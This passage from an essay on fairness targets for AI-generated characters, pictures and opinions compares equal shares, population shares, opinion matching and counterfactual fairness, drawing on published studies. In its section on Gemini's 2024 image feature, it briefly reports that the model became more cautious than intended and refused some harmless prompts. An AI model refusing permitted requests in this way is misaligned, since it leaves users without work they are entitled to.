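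They got almost the same accuracy when they set the target to 20% men and 80% women. The technique works for whatever distribution the developer enters, so its success is not evidence that equal shares are the right choice. Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), whose separate method is also called *FairGen*, say that what counts as fair depends on the use and is often subjective.

Kang and colleagues also point out that random draws can produce unbalanced sets. Even if each picture has a 50% chance of showing a woman, about one in nine sets of ten pictures will have at least eight people of the same gender. Their software instead keeps a record of what it has drawn for similar prompts and favours whichever group has appeared less often.

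### Gemini in February 2024

Early in 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people. Users soon found that it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and about three weeks after the launch Google stopped it from drawing people.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems it had seen in earlier generators, such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, so someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog would see a range of people. But the tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused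 some harmless prompts. Raghavan gave no target percentages, so we can't tell whether Google wanted equal shares or just more variety.

Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, note that critics also faulted Meta's image generator for racially diverse pictures of the American Founding Fathers. They tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which rewrites a short prompt into a longer one before drawing. For "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt asked for a "diverse group", but slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed much diversity. For "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" appeared to show a young white man. The adjustment seemed to depend on the words "a group of", which have little to do with whether diversity is appropriate.

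A defender of equal shares can reply that the target was meant only for prompts that don't settle who should be shown, and that Gemini applied it too widely. That is fair, but it gives up some of the practical advantage of equal shares. "German soldiers in 1943" doesn't mention race, so a check for explicit racial terms could miss it, and the developer needs to know who served in that army. Baum and Villasenor argue that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should also reflect who lives in those cities. If the developer accepts that for "a doctor in Tokyo", it's hard to say why "a doctor", typed by someone in Tokyo, should be treated completely differently.

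Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, according to Michigan Public (2024). Pictures of people returned about six months later with the Imagen 3 model. Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would go first to paying users in English and would not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of minors.

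The *Imagen 3* paper reports the percentage of prompts for which all the pictures showed people of the same perceived gender or the same skin tone. For gender, it fell from 50% with the previous model to 15.48%, and for skin tone, from 25.89% to 19.66%. These figures measure only whether the pictures for a prompt vary, so they could improve without each group appearing equally often. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's description of a more recent model, lists "historically accurate scenes" among the model's uses and sets no demographic target.

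Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reported in August that users were still accusing Gemini of bias. If a prompt names the nationality, as the headline suggests, equal shares can't help, because only what the person is doing can vary.

### What counts as a group

Equal shares don't require population statistics, but they do require a list of groups, and the list makes a large difference. Suppose a population has four groups:

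| Group | Share of population | Equal share | Equal share ÷ population share | Share if group A splits in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 0.42 | 40% (two halves of 20%) |
| B | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 20% |
| C | 8% | 25% | 3.1 | 20% |
| D | 2% | 25% | 12.5 | 20% |

A member of group D gets 30 times the weight of a member of group A (12.5 ÷ 0.42). Some people will accept this to keep D visible. The effect in the last column is harder to accept. If the evaluator starts to count A as two groups, A's total share rises from 25% to 40% and every other group's share falls, although the population has not changed. Merging C and D into "other" would similarly cut their combined share from 50% to 33%.

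The two steering methods show that this happens in practice. Both teams describe their target as uniform, but they use different racial categories. Jiang and colleagues use four, one of which combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino people, so those three groups together get 25% of the pictures. The target would still be met if everyone in that 25% were White. Gaintseva and colleagues use five and count White and Latino people separately, so those two groups together get 40%.

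When an attribute comes in degrees, equal shares also depend on how it is divided into groups. The *Imagen 3* paper sorts the ten tones of the Monk scale, a standard chart of skin colours, into four bands, and the darkest band has two tones. Equal shares for the bands would give those two tones together 25% of the pictures, while equal shares for the ten tones would give them 20%.

### The principle of indifference

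A similar problem arises in probability theory. Under the principle of indifference, you give several possibilities the same probability if you have no reason to think one is more likely than another. But you can often list the possibilities in more than one way.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If you pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random distance from the centre along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius at that point, it is 1/2. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, it is 1/4. Each method treats its possibilities equally, and "at random" doesn't specify which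 to use.

An equal-share target is incomplete in the same way until someone specifies the groups. Bertrand's paradox therefore undermines the idea that equal shares avoid any contestable choice. It doesn't refute the target, because the principle of indifference is about what to believe when you lack information, while the target is about what outputs ought to look like.

One reply is that the problem can sometimes settle the choice. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer to Bertrand's question shouldn't depend on the circle's size or position, because the question doesn't specify them, and that only 1/2 meets this condition. Social categories have no geometry, but the purpose of a target may settle which groups to list. If the aim is to stop pictures from treating some people as outsiders, the list should contain the groups that people treat as outsiders, and left-handed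 people don't need a category. This seems to me the best reply, though it requires defending the list with claims about society that can be as contested as labour statistics.

Gender is an easier case because most evaluators use two categories. Even there, adding a third category for non-binary people would cut women's equal share from 50% to 33%.

Every target needs categories, as defenders also point out, but some targets depend less than equal shares do on how those categories are drawn. A population-proportional target gives group A 60% whether the evaluator counts it as one group or two, because the target gives equal weight to people rather than to categories.

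Someone who mainly wants small groups to stay visible could set a minimum share instead. A 5% floor would raise group D from 2% to 5% and take only three percentage points from the others, and splitting group A would change nothing. The result would still depend on how finely the evaluator divides the small groups, and a 5% floor is impossible with more than 20 groups.

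## Matching the population the system serves

A population-proportional target gives equal weight to each person rather than each category. Its appeal is similar to that of "one person, one vote". A member of a small religion has the same claim to see people like herself in stories as a member of a large one.

The target is also the same for every job, regardless of who currently holds it. If the population is US residents, women should be 49.8% of invented American chief executives, and the same share of invented nurses and engineers.

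### From a population to a target

Zheng and colleagues argue for this target in detail. They justify using a census figure in four steps that a critic can challenge separately, rather than treating the figure as a standard in its own right.

The first step is to identify what a model distributes when it invents people. Zheng and colleagues say it is the possibility of appearing, for example, as a doctor in the world of the story. The model isn't distributing jobs, because nobody gets hired when it writes about a doctor. Zheng and colleagues assume an ordinary use, in which the stories are about the present-day world and nobody has asked for a workforce simulation or for characters aimed at a particular audience.

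The second step is to decide whose representation counts. "A CEO in the United States" names a role and a place, so the reference population could be current chief executives or US residents. Zheng and colleagues choose residents because they hold that it matters whether stories set in a country include or leave out the people who live there. They accept that this choice isn't neutral and that the phrase "in the United States" doesn't require it.

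The third step divides the weight. Once residents count, each gets the same weight *w* unless someone can defend a difference. If *N* people live in the country and *N(a)* of them belong to group *a*, the group's target share is

$$\frac{w \cdot N(a)}{w \cdot N} = \frac{N(a)}{N}$$

This calculation ignores the role, so the target is the same for chief executives and cleaners. That is plausible for gender or religion but not for every attribute. For example, residents include children, so an age target calculated this way would include children among chief executives. Zheng and colleagues apply the rule only to gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

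The last step is to find data that represents the public. A census may miss people, and some sources on sexual orientation cover only adults. Poor data would make the numerical target wrong, but it would not weaken the case for counting residents.

These steps produce a target, but Zheng and colleagues argue that calling a gap between the outputs and the target unfair requires two more premises. The first is that unfairness in the make-up of invented characters is the same thing as distance from the best-justified target. Someone who mainly wants every group to appear at least sometimes would reject this. The second is that the measured score is close to the actual distance from that target. This requires a large enough sample of outputs, good enough population data, and no better-justified target that the researchers failed to consider. Generating more outputs helps only with the sample.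 If several targets survive scrutiny, Zheng and colleagues would report the range of scores across them.

The argument depends mostly on the choice of residents as the reference population. A person who wants invented executives to resemble real ones can point out that the role is in the prompt too. Zheng and colleagues can reply that copying the workforce needs its own purpose, but representing the public is also a purpose, and a novelist may not share it. The argument therefore supports proportional shares only if stories about a country ought to represent its residents equally.

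### How far current models are from resident shares

Zheng and colleagues built AP-Bench to measure the gap. Six models each completed 8,640 tasks, for 51,840 outputs. The prompts combined 12 places, including Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia and China, with six roles: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner. They asked for either a short story or a character description, 30 times for each combination. Half the prompts didn't mention demographics, and the other half told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting what these should be. The main results come from the second half, because the models seldom mentioned most of these attributes unless asked.

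The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from resident shares, averaged over race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. It ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. These are large gaps. A model that put every character into a single group making up 25% of the population would score 0.55. If the models had matched the resident shares exactly, random variation would have produced scores of about 0.03.

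The researchers then replaced the resident targets with equal shares and rescored the same outputs. For an individual combination of attribute, place, role and format, the score changed by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. In Indonesia, for example, about 87% of residents are Muslim, while equal shares across the seven religious categories would make 14% of the characters Muslim. A model that made every Indonesian teacher Muslim would score 0.07 against the resident targets, which is close to a match, and 0.69 against equal shares.

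Some individual scores rose and others fell, so the overall scores changed less than the individual ones. The overall scores ranged from 0.462 to 0.558 when measured against equal shares. All six models were therefore somewhat closer to equal shares than to resident shares, but far from both.

The benchmark has several limits. All the prompts were in English, and the language can change the results a lot. In a separate test of one model, 68% of the characters were women with English prompts and 43% with Chinese prompts. Usable population data covered religion in 11 places, sexual orientation in six and race or ethnicity in five. Requiring a model to state four attributes may also change which people it invents. Another language model labelled the characters, and only one person checked a sample of its labels, although they were mostly right. The scores also measure distance from a target,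 not harm to anyone.

AP-Bench also scores each attribute separately, so a model could match the population on gender and on religion without ever writing about a Muslim woman. Image generators have gaps of this kind. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared 56,000 faces from eight generators with the world's population. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, about a quarter of the share the researchers would expect from an unbiased generator.

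### From characters to opinions

The same target can apply to the answers a chatbot gives when people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a named population is. For a question *x* and every possible answer *y*,

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\text{population}}(y \mid x)$$

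If 60% of Canadians favour a policy, a model that matches Canadians favours it in 60% of its answers. This kind of matching, called distributional pluralism, matters most when a model stands in for a population, for example when researchers test a survey on simulated respondents before paying real ones.

Two datasets from 2023 made it possible to test this with opinion polls, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes both as widely used. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built one of them, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They put each question to a model, recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, and compared those probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

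Their measure takes account of the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. One model always answers "a fair amount", one step away, and another always answers "not at all", three steps away. Total variation distance is 1 for both models, although the first is clearly closer. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves. With *N* possible answers, the agreement score on a question is

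$$1 - \frac{\text{Wasserstein distance}}{N-1}$$

The first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

In that study, all nine models' answers differed more from the American public's than those of any of the 60 groups did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer. Its answers expressed approval of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, making them more uniform than Democrats' answers. All nine models also represented some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

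*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. An Anthropic model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

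Telling the model which country to represent helped on average, but it could also exaggerate that country's views. When the researchers asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model answered "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time, compared with about 31% of Russians. Asking the questions in Russian didn't make the model's answers most similar to those of Russians.

More recent methods come closer without using any survey answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate a country's opinions in four steps:

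1. The method always divides people by age and gender, and a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity also matter for the question.
2. Software uses public statistics to list the country's groups, such as older Catholic women with a degree.
3. A language model writes several different perspectives for each group, since its members don't all agree.
4. A language model answers the question from each perspective, and the software averages the answers, first within each group and then across groups.

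The researchers tested this with four fairly small open models on 28,763 question-country pairs. The distance from the real answers was 8.4% to 26.4% smaller than with an earlier method that used one model for each broad community. With Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.355 to 0.268. (This is the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, so it isn't comparable with the AP-Bench scores.) The estimates are still not a substitute for a survey.

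The estimates were slightly more accurate when every group had equal weight in the final average than when larger groups had more. This doesn't support equal shares, because the target was still the country's actual distribution of opinion. The model's predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to the worse predictions.

### When the total matches and the parts do not

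A model can match a population exactly and still be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers, A and B:

| Group | People choosing A | Model choosing A for that group | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second half | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
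| Whole population | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The errors in the two halves are the same size but run in opposite directions, so they cancel in the total.

If the model is given no information about which group it is answering for, it chooses A half the time and the reversal has no effect. But suppose the two halves are younger and older voters, and a campaign asks the model to simulate the younger ones. The campaign will get the older voters' opinions, even though the model passed its test against the whole electorate.

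Wu and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained their results by using individual survey records to reconstruct the real answers of 79% of the groups in their study. Writing several perspectives per group instead of one cut the error by 32.9% for countries and by 29.9% for groups, so most of the improvement for countries did not come from cancellation.

Nobody can check every possible group in this way. Dividing a survey of 1,000 people by two genders, six age bands and seven religions gives 84 groups of about 12 people each. A measured share of 50% in a group of 12 could be off by more than 25 percentage points, so a model could closely match the survey's results for these groups and still be far from the population.

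### Which population

So far the population has been a country's residents, but a system also has users, and it affects people who never use it. Suppose a city runs a chatbot, and someone asks it whether the city should close more streets to cars. Suppose also that 70% of residents under 40 are in favour, as are 40% of older residents and 20% of people who commute from outside the city.

| Whose opinions count | Who they are | Share in favour |
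|---|---|---|
| Residents | Half are under 40 | 55% |
| Citizens living in the city | 40% are under 40 | 52% |
| Current users of the chatbot | 80% are under 40 | 64% |
| Everyone affected | Two-thirds residents, one-third commuters | 43% |
| One user | Has always supported closing streets | 100% |

All five figures are accurate, and the choice among them determines whether a majority is in favour. If the city wants to predict a referendum, it needs the opinions of citizens who can vote. If it wants to know how much resistance to expect, it should include the commuters. The difference between residents and citizens is small in this example, but it would be very large in a country like Qatar, where most residents are foreigners.

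Zheng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to invented characters. Residents suit general stories about a place, citizens might suit a text about national identity, and the intended readers might suit an advertisement. They don't rank these populations, because the choice has to depend on the text's purpose. A prompt such as "a doctor serving an impoverished district" can also point to a narrower population.

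Some prompts don't name a place. Wei and colleagues asked for "a person" and used the whole world as the reference. Four of the generators they tested came from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, but both groups produced faces with broadly similar demographics. If each developer were supposed to match its home market, similar demographics could hardly be right for both.

### One user's own history

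Recommendation systems often use the narrowest population in the table, a single user. In 2018 Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed calibrated recommendation, in which someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get recommendations that are about 70% romance and 30% action. The reference distribution is the mix of genres in the user's own viewing history, with each film counted equally.

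Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on the idea. Most of the methods start with a list of films that the user is likely to enjoy, typically 100, and choose a shorter list from it that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{predicted enjoyment} - \lambda \times \text{distance from the user's history}$$

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the user's history has no separate weight, and at 1 only the match with that history counts.

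Steck worried that a system built purely for accuracy would recommend nothing but romance, since romance is always the better single guess. However, *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that the 70/30 split can follow from accuracy alone. Suppose the user wants romance on 70% of evenings and action on the other 30%, and will watch only the best film of the right kind. The first few romances on the list help a lot, but an eighth is unlikely to beat the previous seven. If the quality of films follows an exponential distribution (many ordinary films and a few excellent ones), the expected value of a list with *r* romances and *s* action films is proportional to

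$$0.7\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{r}\right) + 0.3\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{s}\right)$$

For a list of ten films, this gives 2.05 for ten romances and 2.37 for the best possible split, seven romances and three action films. The argument requires no premise about fairness, but it depends on how quality varies. If all films of the right kind were equally good, one of each would be enough.

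A user's history is an imperfect guide to what they want now. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that old tastes go out of date, and that someone who has watched only one genre will keep being recommended that genre. This matters more for opinions than for films, because a chatbot that matched each user's previous views would tell people what they already think. Santurkar and colleagues warn that adapting models to users could create echo chambers. Wu and Bodhwani add that a system can predict each individual's preferences well without representing the disagreement in a population.

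### Skewed users, small groups and popular errors

Current users are the easiest population for a company to measure, but they are rarely typical of the public. Matching outputs to their views can also make the user base more skewed. In the city example, suppose some older residents find the chatbot unsympathetic and stop using it, so that 90% of its users are under 40. The target then rises from 64% to 67% in favour of closing streets, although nobody has changed their mind, and the chatbot becomes even less appealing to the people who left.

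Defenders can reply that developers should weight users as pollsters weight respondents. If older people are 20% of users and 50% of residents, each older user counts 2.5 times. This weighting in effect makes residents the target, and it works only if older users think like older people who don't use the chatbot. It can't help when a group is missing. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the people whose feedback OpenAI used for one of its early models were 65 or over. For some products, though, users are the right population. A hospital's scheduling assistant, for example, should suit the nurses who use it, regardless of what the public thinks.

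A second objection is that majorities drown out small groups. If 5% of people hold a view, a proportional model expresses it in one answer out of 20, so someone who asks once will probably not see it. Defenders can reply that many models do worse. In a million answers, a proportional model would express the minority view about 50,000 times, while a model that always gives the most popular answer would never express it.

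That reply works better for stories than for advice. Readers come across many invented characters over time, so they can see the variety. But two people who ask the same question about abortion would get opposite opinions by chance, and neither would know the other answer existed. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. One alternative, which they call Overton pluralism, is to put several reasonable views in every answer.

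The objection about popular errors is harder to answer. If 30% of a population believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a model that matches the population will call it dangerous in 30% of its answers on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that harmful opinions would appear often if they were common. Santurkar and colleagues make a similar point about human biases, and advise developers to use the paper's scores to find problems, not as targets to maximise.

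A developer could match the population only on questions that have no correct answer, or could remove unreasonable answers first, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. If three answers have 50%, 30% and 20% support and the developer removes the last, the other two rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. Either way, someone has to decide which questions are open or which answers are unreasonable. The population's own opinions can't settle that, because both methods are meant to overrule some of them.

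For some uses, however, a model should reproduce the errors. A health agency planning a vaccination campaign needs to know how many people have false beliefs about the vaccine, and it would be misled if every simulated respondent were well informed. But a parent who asks a chatbot whether the vaccine is safe needs the correct answer every time.

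## Matching a world corrected for injustice

Population shares don't depend on who currently holds a job, but they can still reflect past wrongs. If a government expelled half of a minority a century ago, the minority is probably a smaller share of residents today than it otherwise would be, and a census target uses that smaller share. A corrected-world target would instead use the share the minority would have had without the expulsion.

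The case for correction is strongest where matching current data would perpetuate an injustice. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Housing is segregated by race, and some neighbourhoods have more police and therefore more arrests, although no race is more likely to break the law. If the city follows a forecast that matches the records, it sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, so the forecast could be perfectly calibrated against next year's arrests and still be unjust.

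Equal shares may not correct the injustice either. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a country's adults but holds 4% of senior jobs because employers discriminated against it. Without the discrimination, it might hold 10%, or perhaps 8% if its members are younger on average. Splitting the jobs equally between two groups would give it 50%, far more than it would have held without the discrimination.

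### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned this idea into a test for decisions about individuals. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Changing the group also changes whatever group membership causes, such as the quality of the person's schooling.

Suppose a person belongs to group *a*, and *r* is everything on their record, including their group. Write *Ŷ(g)* for the prediction they would receive if their group were *g* and their background traits stayed the same. Background traits are those that nothing else in the causal model affects. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction *y* and every other group *a′*,

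$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid r] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid r]$$

The left side is the chance of prediction *y* for the person as they are, and the right side is the chance if the same person were in group *a′*. Both sides use the person's actual record, because that record is the evidence about their background traits.

Suppose Maya scores 60 on a college entrance test, and worse schooling costs every member of her group 10 points. The test of fairness has five steps:

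1. Draw the causal model. Group affects schooling, and schooling and ability both affect the score. For Maya's group, the score is ability minus 10, and for everyone else it equals ability.
2. Infer her background trait. A score of 60 means that her ability is 70.
3. Change her group and keep her ability at 70.
4. Recompute her score, which is now 70.
5. Compare the college's prediction for her in the two cases.

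Software that relies on the raw score fails because it uses 60 in one case and 70 in the other. Software that relies on inferred ability passes because it uses 70 in both cases. The college should therefore treat Maya as if she had scored 70.

An applicant from the other group who scores 60 stays at 60, so the software needs data on each applicant's group. Deleting that data can make the results less fair. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of that race, even though it doesn't record anyone's race. If the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can work out how much of the preference for red cars reflects aggressive driving.

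The researchers tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. A model that used everything, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, which are 5% to 6% larger. The researchers believed that social bias also affected the first-year grades, so the larger errors don't necessarily mean that the fair models were worse at predicting what students can do.

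Maya's example assumes that ability has the same distribution in both groups, which Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) call "we're all equal" in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. Corrected scores therefore have the same distribution in both groups, so any pass mark admits both at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent in general. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion. Kusner and colleagues had derived demographic parity only under certain conditions, chiefly that the records reveal each person's background traits exactly.

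Equal selection rates also don't determine who is selected within each group. A college could admit the best fifth of one group and a random fifth of the other. That satisfies demographic parity, but a talented applicant in the second group would have had a better chance of admission in the first. Rosenblatt proposes preserving people's order within each group, which would rule this out.

### Deciding which causes are unfair

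Removing every effect of group membership can be a mistake. *SPARC* (2024), a paper on applying causal fairness to large models, gives the example of diseases that occur mostly in one sex. A diagnostic program that ignored the patient's sex would be less accurate for no good reason.

The best-known disputed case is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it disappeared within departments. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect of gender through choice of department as fair. They define a path as a chain of causes from a person's group to the decision. A decision meets their criterion if it would stay the same when the person's group is changed only along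 the unfair paths.

Kusner and colleagues also accept the effect of department choice, provided that the choice was under the applicant's control. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) disagree in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, arguing that the perception of mathematics as a male subject is part of what anti-discrimination efforts should change. The admission figures can't settle this disagreement, since both sides agree on them.

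The same question arises for Maya. Suppose members of her group lose 6 of the 10 points because they choose fewer advanced courses, and 4 because their schools have less money. If the college judges the effect of course choice fair, it should correct only for the funding. In the simplest models, where effects add up, Chiappa and Gillam subtract the unfair effect from the prediction:

$$60 - (-4) = 64$$

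These judgments also determine the target distribution. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the pass mark is 70. Scores in Maya's group are spread evenly from 40 to 80, and scores in the other group from 50 to 90.

| Causes the college judges unfair | Maya's corrected score | Her group's share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 33% |
| School funding | 64 | 41% |
| Course choice | 66 | 44% |
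| Both | 70 | 50% |

Every row uses the same scores and causal model, so the rows differ only in their moral judgment about funding and course choice. More facts about the causes might help someone choose a row, but a larger sample would not. If 2 of the 6 points arose because school counsellors steered pupils away from advanced courses, someone who respects free choice could still call those 2 points unfair and correct Maya's score to 66.

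The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind counterfactuals are generally impossible to test fully, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. An average gap of 10 points could mean that everyone in Maya's group lost 10, or that half of them lost 20 and the rest lost nothing. Maya's corrected score would be 60, 70 or 80, depending on whether she lost 0, 10 or 20 points. The researchers advise treating causal models as provisional and, where experts disagree, requiring predictions to be approximately fair under several models at once.

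For generated text and pictures, a developer can't start from the individual, since an invented chief executive has no real ability that the developer could infer. The developer would have to estimate what share of real chief executives each group would make up without injustice, and match that share in the output. The estimate could vary a lot depending on whether it removes only discrimination in promotion or also unequal schooling and the unequal division of childcare.

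### Temporary over-representation

Some people want to show excluded groups more often than they would appear in a just world, to remedy past exclusion. Suppose women would be 45% of American chief executives without discrimination. A developer might make women 60% of the fictional chief executives in its model's outputs for some years, to counteract decades of stories and pictures of male chief executives.

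Zheng and colleagues describe this as a family of possible targets. In its simplest form, each group *a* has a population share *p(a)* and a weight *w(a)*, and its target share is

$$\frac{w(a)\,p(a)}{\sum_b w(b)\,p(b)}$$

A group's share rises from 10% to 30% if it gets a weight of about 3.9 while everyone else keeps a weight of 1. The other groups' combined share then falls from 90% to 70%, so a second disadvantaged group that also makes up 10% of the population drops to 7.8%.

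A general wish for more visibility therefore doesn't define a target. Zheng and colleagues say that defenders must specify which groups to adjust, in which direction, by how much and on what basis, and how to divide the remaining share. They also need to say what the remedy is meant to achieve. Increasing every small group's share would be a poor substitute, because some small groups may be powerful, some large groups may be excluded, and a national minority may be the majority in its own region.

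Defenders of a temporary remedy also need to say when it ends, whether on a fixed date or when a result is reached, such as women making up 45% of actual chief executives. The time needed to reach that result depends partly on the size of the boost. In the earlier simple model, if pictures close a tenth of the gap between real and depicted shares each year and nothing else changes, women would go from 33% to 45% in about six years if 60% of the depicted executives were women, and in about twelve years if 50% were. The true effect of pictures on careers is unknown and could be far smaller, in which case a remedy tied to this result might never end.

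Counting outputs also can't show that the remedy is working. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model could reach 30% by accident or through crude diversity tuning that ignores context. It could also reach 30% while putting the group only in stereotyped roles.

### Whether a person's race or sex can change on its own

The third step in Maya's example changed her group and kept her ability the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such a step relies on a mistaken view of what a social group is. Causal models of this kind rely on modularity, the assumption that you can change one cause-and-effect link without changing the others.

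Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to Catholicism. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ are part of what Catholicism is, even though someone could draw a diagram in which being Catholic causes them. A single Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics attended Saturday Shabbat services instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In the same way, they argue, expectations about careers and school subjects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, so there is no separate "sex" that causes them. They would first describe what makes up a social group and then debate which ways of treating its members are wrong.

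*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by considering theories of race. Sceptics think races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists think history and political power created racial categories, which makes it hard to change one person's race without changing the rest of society. Such a change fits most easily with the theory that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated.

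Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which imagined world is the right comparison. Suppose a university rejects Nora, a Latina applicant. Whether it would have admitted her "if she had not been Latina" may depend on whether the imagined Nora grew up in the same neighbourhood and went to the same school. They think no neutral viewpoint settles which world is most similar to ours, and they ask anyone who uses the method to state such choices, including their view of what race is.

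Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Researchers already change one of these, perceived race, by sending employers job applications under different names. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what the perception of race is. That objection seems too strict for this experiment, because employers who prefer otherwise identical applications with certain names are discriminating, whichever theory of race is correct. But the experiment tests only the employer's decision, so it can't show how an applicant would have turned out after a different childhood.

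A more recent reply, *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), uses a different kind of counterfactual, called backtracking, in which the causal laws stay intact and any change is traced to different earlier circumstances. This avoids assuming that group membership can vary separately from everything else.

In Maya's case, the college can ask a simpler question about what she would have scored at a better-funded school, which doesn't require imagining her as a different race. Researchers can look for evidence by comparing schools that received more money with similar schools that did not. This approach works for wrongs that can be described separately from the group, such as a funding gap. It works less well for the expectations Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe, because those affect a person from birth and in nearly every setting.

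### What causal criteria do to admissions

Even if the counterfactuals make sense, using them as a rule can have bad results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a college with 100,000 applicants, in which one group had fewer educational opportunities and lower average test scores. For each of the several causal criteria they tested, some alternative policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group than the best policy that satisfied the criterion.

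They then proved that, for most of these criteria, a similar result holds for almost every possible distribution of applicants. In the college example, everyone who values graduation and is neutral or positive about diversity would prefer the alternative. Causal criteria don't make every group worse off, though, because the number of places is fixed, so if the alternative admits more people from one group, it admits fewer from the other.

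Counterfactual fairness had an especially odd effect in the simulation, because it forced the college to admit people by lottery. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Group membership affects different people's scores by different amounts, so an applicant with a given score might have had any score in the other group.
2. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires that her average chance, over all the scores she might have had in the other group, be just as high.
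3. Nobody's chance is above the highest, so the average can equal it only if everyone in the other group has that same chance.
4. Anyone in her own group might also have had any of the scores in the other group, so they must have the same chance too.

If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, it could use age but still not test scores.

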